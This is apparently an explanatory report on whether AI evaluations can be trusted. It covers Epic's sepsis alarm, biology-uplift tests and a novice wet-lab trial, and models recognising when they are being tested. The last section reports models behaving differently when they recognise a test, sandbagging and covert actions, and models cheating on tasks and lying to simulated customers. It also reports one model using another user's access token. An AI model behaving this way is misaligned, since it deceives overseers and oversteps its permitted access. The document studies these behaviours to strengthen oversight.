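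The remaining cause is what researchers call label leakage. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. The score can therefore rise because the doctor has noticed the problem, which makes the model look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

Kamran and colleagues tested the alarm on 77,582 hospital stays. When they counted every score up to discharge, including those from after sepsis had set in, the AUC was 0.87. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62. But in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before that point. When the researchers also removed scores from after such an order, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

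Leakage probably doesn't explain all of that last drop, since a patient's record contains less information early in a stay. The researchers built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The larger drop of 0.15 for Epic's model suggests that it depended partly on what clinicians had already done.

Results from two Houston emergency departments fit this explanation. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that among patients with both an alarm and sepsis, half of the alarms came after the sepsis had begun. The model caught only 14.7% of cases in the six hours before onset, and 7.6% of its alarms were followed by sepsis within six hours. The researchers thought the patients' ethnic backgrounds had contributed, as most were Hispanic or Black, but they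 did not compare the alarm's accuracy between groups.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

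A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and would have missed more. Changing the threshold also doesn't change the AUC. In a comparison at five other hospitals, reported by EHRIntelligence, Epic's model at thresholds of 8 to 10 gave fewer false alarms than simpler scoring rules but missed more cases and warned later. The 183 patients were about 7% of those with sepsis, and the model raised alarms in roughly 6,900 stays. Whether that is worth the staff's time depends on how quickly they can check an alarm and how much patients benefit from earlier treatment.

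Some evidence suggests that the alarm can be worth using. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised study in its emergency department in which staff saw the alarm for some patients and gave the others usual care. Patients in the alarm group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Unlike an AUC, these results measure what happened to patients. However, the study took place in one hospital, where the system alerted pharmacists as well as doctors, so the benefit may depend on that arrangement.

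### The second version

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The company released it in 2022. Version 2 uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection and worsening organ function, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients.

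Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained version 2. Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's claim held up elsewhere. Version 2 also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions, since counting only the scores from before clinicians' first relevant order lowered its AUC by 0.03 at most.

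The alarms were live during the study, which may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to help identify sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, and still found an AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3. But the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only the scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

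False alarms remain a problem. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alarms were correct across the four health systems. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that even figures like these may overstate the model's performance. They ran version 2 silently and without retraining at three hospitals near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, the common method, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alarms for each true one. When they instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each true one.

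Other studies that judged individual scores found smaller drops. Wong and colleagues still found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. The Boston researchers calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission and averaged them. This may be a harder test, because they never compared patients who had just arrived with patients who had been in hospital for days. The lack of retraining may also have contributed to the larger drop.

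### What a local check can find, and what it takes

Many hospitals install sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues. Developers often don't test their models elsewhere either. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* reviewed 84 studies of models that predict which sepsis patients will die, and found that only 17 included an external validation. So few tests make it hard to say how often medical AI loses accuracy at new sites.

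*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar case outside sepsis, Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. IBM publicised rates of agreement with a panel of doctors as high as 96% for lung cancer, while a Korean study of colon cancer found 49%. The Korean figure rose to 66% under a looser definition of agreement, so, as with the sepsis model, both the patients and the way performance was measured had changed.

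A local check can find the right threshold, which varies widely between hospitals. Epic suggests starting the evaluation of version 2 at a score of 25. But to catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. At 25, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of cases, and Emory would get more alarms than it needed to reach 60%.

It can also reveal gaps in a hospital's data. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a standard blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. The researchers left these patients out of the published AUCs.

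A local check of this kind will miss patients whose sepsis nobody treated, because the usual way of finding Sepsis-3 cases in records requires a culture and antibiotics. A good AUC also doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used 85,160 encounters from eight New York hospitals that were considering Epic's score, and found that a model with a higher AUC can do less good than one with a lower AUC when staff have time to respond to only some of the alarms.

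The work is considerable. At Mass General Brigham, the Boston-area system that Dutta and colleagues studied, staff matched the model's inputs to their own records, retrained it on about 250,000 encounters, ran it silently for five and a half months and checked a sample of patient records by hand. A large hospital system can do this, but a small hospital may have too few cases. To measure a sensitivity of around 60% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 370 cases of sepsis. The two smallest hospitals in the system had 102 between them during the silent run. At that rate, one such hospital would need more than three years to collect enough.

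## From written biology tests to the laboratory bench

Before AI developers release a model, they have to judge how likely it is that someone will use its help to cause a deadly outbreak. They have no count of outcomes to check that judgment against, whereas a hospital with a sepsis alarm can eventually count how many of its patients had sepsis and how many of those the alarm caught.

OpenAI classifies a model as High capability if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", as Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports. Anthropic has a similar threshold, CB-1, for a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Its higher threshold, CB-2, is for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Testing directly whether a model meets these thresholds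 would be too dangerous, so developers rely on proxies.

### What developers measure instead

A written test is the cheapest proxy. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Novices with a model's help scored 28%. The novices may have used older models, but the gap between their score and the models' suggests that much of a model's knowledge does not reach the person using it.

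Other tests come closer to what a novice would do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best models did up to 90% better than human experts in tests of advising people whose experiments had failed. The institute also asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Their odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which, across eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

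Odds ratios are easy to misread. The institute found an odds ratio of 4.7, which Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported as a workable plan being "almost five times more likely". If 20% of the internet group had written a workable plan, for example, that ratio would imply about 54% in the other group, so a workable plan would be only 2.7 times as likely.

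Developers also ask specialists to question a model and judge how much it would help an attacker. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists this kind of expert red-teaming alongside two trials of written planning and several automated tests.

To get from any of these results to a claim about risk, a developer has to make several inferences.

| Inference | Public evidence | Validation |
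|---|---|---|
| A model that scores well gives novices good advice | Novices with models scored well below models alone | Weak |
| Good advice leads to a workable written plan | Trials of written planning; laboratory checks of selected plans | Partial |
| A novice with a workable plan succeeds at the bench | One large trial, with mid-2025 models | Partial and imprecise |
| Success at separate tasks means success at a whole project | Opinions of forecasters | None |
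| More people able to do the work means more attacks | Opinions of forecasters | None |

People disagree most about the step from a written plan to laboratory work. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biologists depend on skills that written instructions do not convey, which they learn instead from mentors and repeated failure. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately can take a student dozens of attempts. If a lack of these skills is the main obstacle, a model that writes excellent instructions may make little difference.

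### The novice trial

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this step in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. About half came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

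The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks, which together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Laboratories commonly use this virus in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants laboratory techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

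The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the group with models did better, and *P* is the probability that it would do better by at least the observed margin if the models had no effect.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), *P* = 0.759 |
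| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25, *P* = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, participants who met the attendance rule | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28, *P* = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated by pooling all five | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with models also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, that group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This analysis and the pooled estimate both suggest some benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the pooled estimate deserves less weight than the main result.

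The result surprised most people who had followed the written tests. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict it. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks.

### Did the written tests overstate the risk?

The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that written biology tests show how much a model would help a novice in the laboratory. The researchers point out that experts write the questions in most of these tests, using technical terms and supplying the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. Joe Torres, a co-author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".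 Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

Newer tests also suggest that answering questions is easier than running experiments. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked what to do next. The best agents interpreted earlier experiments well but met only about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. Given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a similar test of 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because tests built from figures in published papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

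Yet the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the rates in both groups were far lower. They calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from about 7% to 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have had a 27% chance of missing even a tripling of the odds.

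The trial is poor evidence about whether the models helped more novices succeed, but it is more informative about the absolute success rate. Four of 77 people succeeded, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 1% to 13%, well below the 27% that forecasters expected. This is good evidence that few novices could do this work in eight weeks with mid-2025 models.

More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which also casts some doubt on the importance of tacit skill. The researchers had expected far fewer to succeed at a task that people usually learn from a mentor.

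A later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice had caused some of the failures. The analysis, a joint project of SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, drew on conversations and notebooks from the group with models and concentrated on the DNA task, which began with planning on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting a key planning decision right, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a workable plan in their final attempt, and the success rate at the bench among those 29 was 41%.

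That figure may be too high for the group as a whole, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it shows that poor laboratory technique was not the only problem. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. SecureBio built the virology test whose relevance the trial had called into question, so it has some stake in this explanation, though anyone with access to the notebooks could check the count.

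Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Transformer reports that the UK AI Security Institute's own laboratory studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. The institute says it hopes to release more of these results. Without a comparison group's success rate, this finding does not conflict with Active Site's, because some of Active Site's novices also succeeded, both with and without models.

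### How far one trial generalises

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, tasks, setting and AI system. In the Active Site trial, that combination was novices in Boston with four hours of AI training, AI models from summer 2025, a period of eight weeks, and a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked.

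The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. But they had only 156 hours of laboratory time and could not study at home, while a determined attacker could work for a year and get much better at using the models. The trial is also weak evidence about people with more training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university biology may gain more from the models than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and check the answers.

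The guidelines also recommend a stricter statistical standard than most fields use, with a *P* value below 0.005 for new causal claims. The trial's strongest result for growing cells, the earlier finish (*P* = 0.02), does not meet that standard. The guidelines also recommend keeping the model version fixed, but Active Site gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out late in the trial. Real users would probably have adopted the new models too, but the result therefore describes a changing mixture of models.

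The trial was otherwise careful. The researchers registered the main outcome before work began and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They disclosed that they had lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus after the trial ended, also before they knew the groups. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. These precautions make the result more credible for the configuration tested. They don't show that it holds for a 2026 model, just as a careful study of the sepsis alarm in Michigan could not establish its accuracy in Houston.

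### Deciding without the answer

Developers usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that companies launched four leading models while it was running. The cost was not unusual, since one set of written biology tests cost an estimated $2.9 million. Time and skilled organisers were harder to find than money.

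Until recently, companies could often argue that a model that did worse than experts on a written biology test was unlikely to be of much help to a novice. They could no longer argue this once models beat the experts, but a high score did not prove that a model was dangerous.

OpenAI faced this situation with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The system answered four of ten questions correctly on one difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for the earlier model o3, but did about as well as o3 on several others. Experts who examined it saw substantial potential to help users, particularly those with laboratory experience. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system met its threshold for High capability, but it applied that classification and its safeguards anyway, including closer automatic checks on every prompt about biology.

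This was a reasonable way to use an unvalidated test, because a weak proxy can justify a precaution even when it cannot support a claim of safety. If OpenAI was wrong, biologists would get some needless refusals, but waiting for proof could have led to enormous and irreversible damage if the system was dangerous.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who otherwise could not make such weapons. It treated stronger models, including Claude Mythos 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July, as having reached CB-1, but concluded that none of them had reached CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It made the same two judgements for Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some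 uncertainty", and released the public version with the same biological safeguards as an earlier model.

The uncertainty has different consequences at the two thresholds. Anthropic treats CB-1 as met and adds safeguards, but it treats CB-2 as not met, so it relies on its tests to show that a dangerous ability is absent, which is much harder to establish. The novice trial is little help here because CB-2 concerns what a model adds to the work of experts. METR's author expects trials with expert teams to be considerably harder to run, partly because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

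The same author proposes large trials about twice a year, which developers could use to check the faster tests they run on every model. Testing laboratories would call the trial the reference method. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if the results are worrying, which it cannot do once it has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

### Who is competent to judge

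Judging these results takes knowledge of dangerous pathogens, trial design, and how to get the best from an AI model. Few people have all three, and expertise in one does not reliably carry over to another, as the forecasts of the Active Site trial show.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people with strong forecasting records | 8% | 16% |
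| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A group of 30 biosecurity experts fell between the two. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences uncertain. The virologists expected the models to add 10 percentage points, close to the forecasters' 8, but they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI. People who have done this work for years may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. Developers who ask virologists how much a model would help a novice should probably also ask someone who teaches beginners.

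Secrecy further reduces the number of people who can judge these tests. The UK AI Security Institute sensibly withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks resemble the real threat. Active Site could publish far more because it used a relatively harmless stand-in. As a test gets closer to the real threat, its designers can disclose less about it, so readers have to rely more on the designers' competence and impartiality.

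Some safeguards don't require publishing the dangerous parts. An institute can disclose how many people took part, how it formed the groups, what share of each group succeeded and how it checked the scoring, and let a few cleared specialists inspect the rest. Active Site's advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publication and approved it. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

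## When the model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that an exchange is a test rather than actual use. A model might recognise a test from a company's implausible name, a dilemma that is too neat, or a question it has seen in a published benchmark.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a result can be distorted when a model knows it is being tested. In a test of behaviour, the model may act better than usual because it is being watched, or worse because it has concluded that the scenario is fictional and nobody will get hurt. In a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose (sandbagging) or use its knowledge that the task is a test to cheat.

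The arithmetic of the 300 English requests shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model recognises a share *r* of the requests as tests and never fails on those, but fails at a rate *p* on the others. If it passes all *n* requests, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about

3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*))

If the model recognises none of the requests as tests, 300 trials without a failure give the usual upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. If it recognises half of them, the bound rises to 2%, which an assessor could accept. At 80% recognition the bound is 5%, and at 99% the test no longer limits the failure rate. The formula also assumes that the recognised requests are otherwise like the rest. They may instead be the high-stakes ones, since few real users ask a model to choose between blackmail and being shut down.

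### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored the answers with the AUC, the statistic used for the sepsis alarm. Here it is the chance that the model rates a test transcript as more likely to be a test than a real one. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family scored highest.

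These scores depend partly on how researchers ask. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose questions for each model separately. They also found that every model rated real conversations as more lifelike if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, so a score can partly reflect which model wrote the conversations being rated. A more basic limitation is that the question itself introduces the idea of a test. A model that answers correctly when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while it works.

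To avoid suggesting to the model that it is being tested, evaluators can read its written reasoning, or chain of thought, for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". Researchers call this verbalised awareness. This method misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute that show how far the two measures can diverge.

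| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked the test out of a pair when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |

An assessor who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by about four-fifths. The figures for pairs are the easiest to interpret, because guessing would score 50%. The figures for single tests could rise just because a model has become more likely to call everything a test. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* predicts that later versions will get better at spotting tests and will say so less often, partly because it will be too obvious to need saying.

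A third method is to examine the model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly downloadable models. They recorded each model's activity on 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity to define a direction, then measured how far new prompts moved the model's activity along it. In all six models, this measure separated real chats from test questions with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no written sign that it knew it was being tested. Across prompts, the correlation between the internal measure and written remarks about being tested was below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than the correlation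 for a random direction.

The internal signal may have been picking up differences in subject and style between real chats and benchmark questions, rather than a belief about being tested. It therefore does not establish that the models knew and kept quiet. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In one small model, strengthening internal features linked to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming.

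*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A statement such as "awareness was low" is hard to use without that information.

### Does behaviour change?

If a model recognises every test but behaves the same, the results still hold. Several groups have therefore altered a model's awareness of being tested to see whether its behaviour changed.

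One technique is to edit the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that when researchers removed reasoning about being tested from OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An assessor who reported the lower figure would have understated the rate without such reasoning by nearly half. In a separate comparison, inserting reasoning about being tested lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

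Another technique is steering, in which researchers add or subtract a pattern of internal activity while the model runs. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), the open model QwQ showed awareness of being tested on 22.9% of a sample of harmful requests, and steering lowered this to zero or raised it to 54.7%. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), steering of this kind also changes how often models comply with harmful requests.

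But some tests hold up well. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to strengthen and suppress test awareness in a version of Llama 3.3. Strengthening it lowered the model's self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing it left the score nearly unchanged. The model could evidently look safer when it suspected a test, but it had mentioned one in under 1% of ordinary runs, so there was little suspicion to remove. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

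These findings can all be true, because the models and tests differed. An assessor therefore can't apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness and has to measure its effect on the model and test in question.

### The outside assessments of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, after an assessment of its alignment, meaning how well its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, received early versions on 24 and 26 January. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's output often included statements that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time. It wrote in Anthropic's system card that the testing "should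 not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

Later papers tend to shorten Apollo's explanation for declining. Heidari and colleagues write that Apollo declined because verbalised awareness of being tested was high enough to make its evaluations unreliable. This is accurate but incomplete, because time was also a factor. Apollo thought better experiments were possible but did not have them ready.

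The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model for three working days. It saw no attempts to sabotage AI safety research, but warned that evaluation awareness complicated the result. The institute rarely saw the model mention being tested, while Apollo often did. The two may have tested different versions of the model, but they also used different scenarios, and some scenarios are easier to recognize as tests. Evaluation awareness is therefore better understood as something that depends on the test as well as the model.

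Anthropic did not think the model's awareness of being tested was keeping the company from learning about important alignment problems. It had steered the model in four ways to suppress that awareness and repeated many of its tests. One of the four, based on the difference between "undergoing testing" and "having a conversation", moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The steered model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the business deploying it. Its overall rate of misaligned behaviour rose above that of the unsteered Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. The rate stayed near zero on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Scores on two sets of biology questions did not change significantly, so Anthropic found no sign that the model was hiding knowledge on them.

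Anthropic offered two explanations for the extra cooperation with misuse. The model might help with misuse more often in deployment than the ordinary tests suggested. Or suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises a malicious request, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real one. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

The near-zero rates are also less reassuring than they look. In the blackmail test, steering almost eliminated written remarks about being tested, but signs of awareness in the model's internal activity remained fairly common. Anthropic's count may be too high, because it sampled 50 points in each answer and counted the answer if any one of them showed a sign. Still, the steered model may often have recognised the test.

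### METR's review

After releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. One of the report's four main claims was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment. Anthropic called evaluation awareness the biggest challenge for such assessments, but considered it "adequately managed" at the model's level of capability.

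METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rated its agreement with that claim "Uncertain". METR expected the model to recognise that many of the scenarios were artificial. It thought the results were not very informative without a closer study of how often this happened and how it affected the model's behaviour. METR also listed misbehaviour that suggested the assessment might have missed other problems. For example, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not run or checked the two models in the same way.

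METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's case also rested on evidence beyond the alignment assessment. METR accepted that the company's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous hidden goals and that the model would struggle to carry out an ambitious harmful plan under monitoring, though it found the evidence on the model's capabilities thin. The public had also been using the model for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident otherwise.

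That last reason is somewhat persuasive, because ordinary users don't write prompts that look like tests. But nobody had this evidence when Anthropic decided to release the model. A few weeks without known incidents are also much stronger evidence against frequent failures than against rare sabotage by a model that waits for a good opportunity.

METR (2026) published two reviews of the report, one of the version it first received in February and one of a revised draft from March, and recommended that people read the first review. The second dropped two significant objections and six minor ones after Anthropic changed its text. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and it wants to limit that right to redactions in future. In this case, METR reworded one minor point to protect confidential information.

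### When an evaluator should decline

A competent assessor recognises when a method has stopped working. The laboratory standard requires a recorded basis for an interpretation, and Apollo concluded that it did not have one. The UK institute's decision to report was also defensible, because it described what the model did in the institute's own tasks and explained why the model might behave differently given a real opportunity for sabotage. A clean result can support a statement about behaviour in specific tasks even when it can't support a judgement about alignment in general.

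A model's high awareness that it is being tested doesn't seem a good enough reason on its own for an evaluator to decline to draw a general conclusion. The evaluator could first try to reduce that awareness and see whether behaviour changes. If awareness falls a long way and behaviour stays the same, the method probably still works for that model. If behaviour gets worse, the evaluator can report the worse figure. If the evaluator can't reduce awareness enough to find out, or has no time to try, it should decline to conclude in general that something dangerous is absent.

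Bad behaviour in a test is usually still informative. Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds in a simulated vending business, which shows at least that it can behave this way. METR gave the finding somewhat less weight because the model occasionally indicated that it thought it was in a game. A clean result from a model that has recognised the test, such as Apollo's, is much weaker evidence.

An evaluator can also check its method on models with planted faults, as Anthropic has done with models it deliberately made misaligned. Its automated audit found the problem in seven of ten versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 instructed to behave oddly, and rated all four subtly misaligned versions of Sonnet 4 worse than normal ones. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified three saboteur models based on Sonnet 4.5 without wrongly flagging either of two harmless models.

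This is real method validation, and few developers have published anything like it. But all of these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic made a serious effort to hide the fault in only one major exercise, which used a still smaller model. Going by the UK institute's figures, Opus 4.6 seems considerably better than Sonnet 4.5 at spotting a test, so a method that catches faults in models that rarely notice they are being tested may miss them in Opus 4.6.

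*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on the system card, argues that Anthropic treated Apollo's failure to reach a conclusion as a procedural detail when it should have been a warning. Anthropic did print Apollo's statement and describe the outcome as inconclusive, and it had a great deal of other evidence. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of the process, because Apollo received its first version of the model less than two weeks before the system card appeared. If a company can release a model on schedule after an outside evaluator asks for more experiments, the evaluator's refusal to draw a conclusion has little practical effect.

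### Realistic tests, real use and deeper access

Making tests more realistic is the obvious remedy. When testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the model the same tools and standing instructions that Anthropic engineers use, based some scenarios on real internal work, and filtered out implausible messages. In small models, the cues can be crude. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) combined steering with edits to telltale phrases and changed the behaviour of compact models in about 71% of cases. As models approached 12 billion parameters, still small by current standards, they relied more on reasoning about the situation and on remembered benchmarks. Editing a few phrases is unlikely to fool a model that suspects from the whole situation that it is being tested.

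Data from actual use avoids the problem of artificial scenarios. Anthropic used an AI monitor to check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in its engineers' coding tool during internal testing. Staff reports and monitoring revealed concerning behaviour. In one case the model needed to log in to a code-hosting service, found an access token that it identified as another user's, and used it. METR recommended raising the monitored share to nearly 100%. But real use seldom includes the rare, high-stakes situations that matter most for assessing sabotage risk, and the company can collect the data only after people start using the model.

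In May 2026, Apollo Research argued for a third remedy, which is to give outside evaluators deeper access. Apollo wants them to have the model's raw reasoning, its internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards and the ability to train the model further. It also argues that if a company uses steering to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, outsiders should be able to do the same. Apollo's experiment on o3 would have been impossible with ordinary access because it involved editing the model's reasoning. Apollo also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which found unverbalised awareness in 6.5% of cases and verbalised awareness in 0.8%.

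Apollo, as an evaluator, would benefit from deep access to models, but its case for that access is good. It says that evaluators without deep access must assume that a model's awareness of being tested always materially affects the results. This goes further than the evidence, since some tests barely changed when researchers suppressed that awareness. But the assumption is a sensible precaution when evaluators claim that a model lacks a dangerous tendency.

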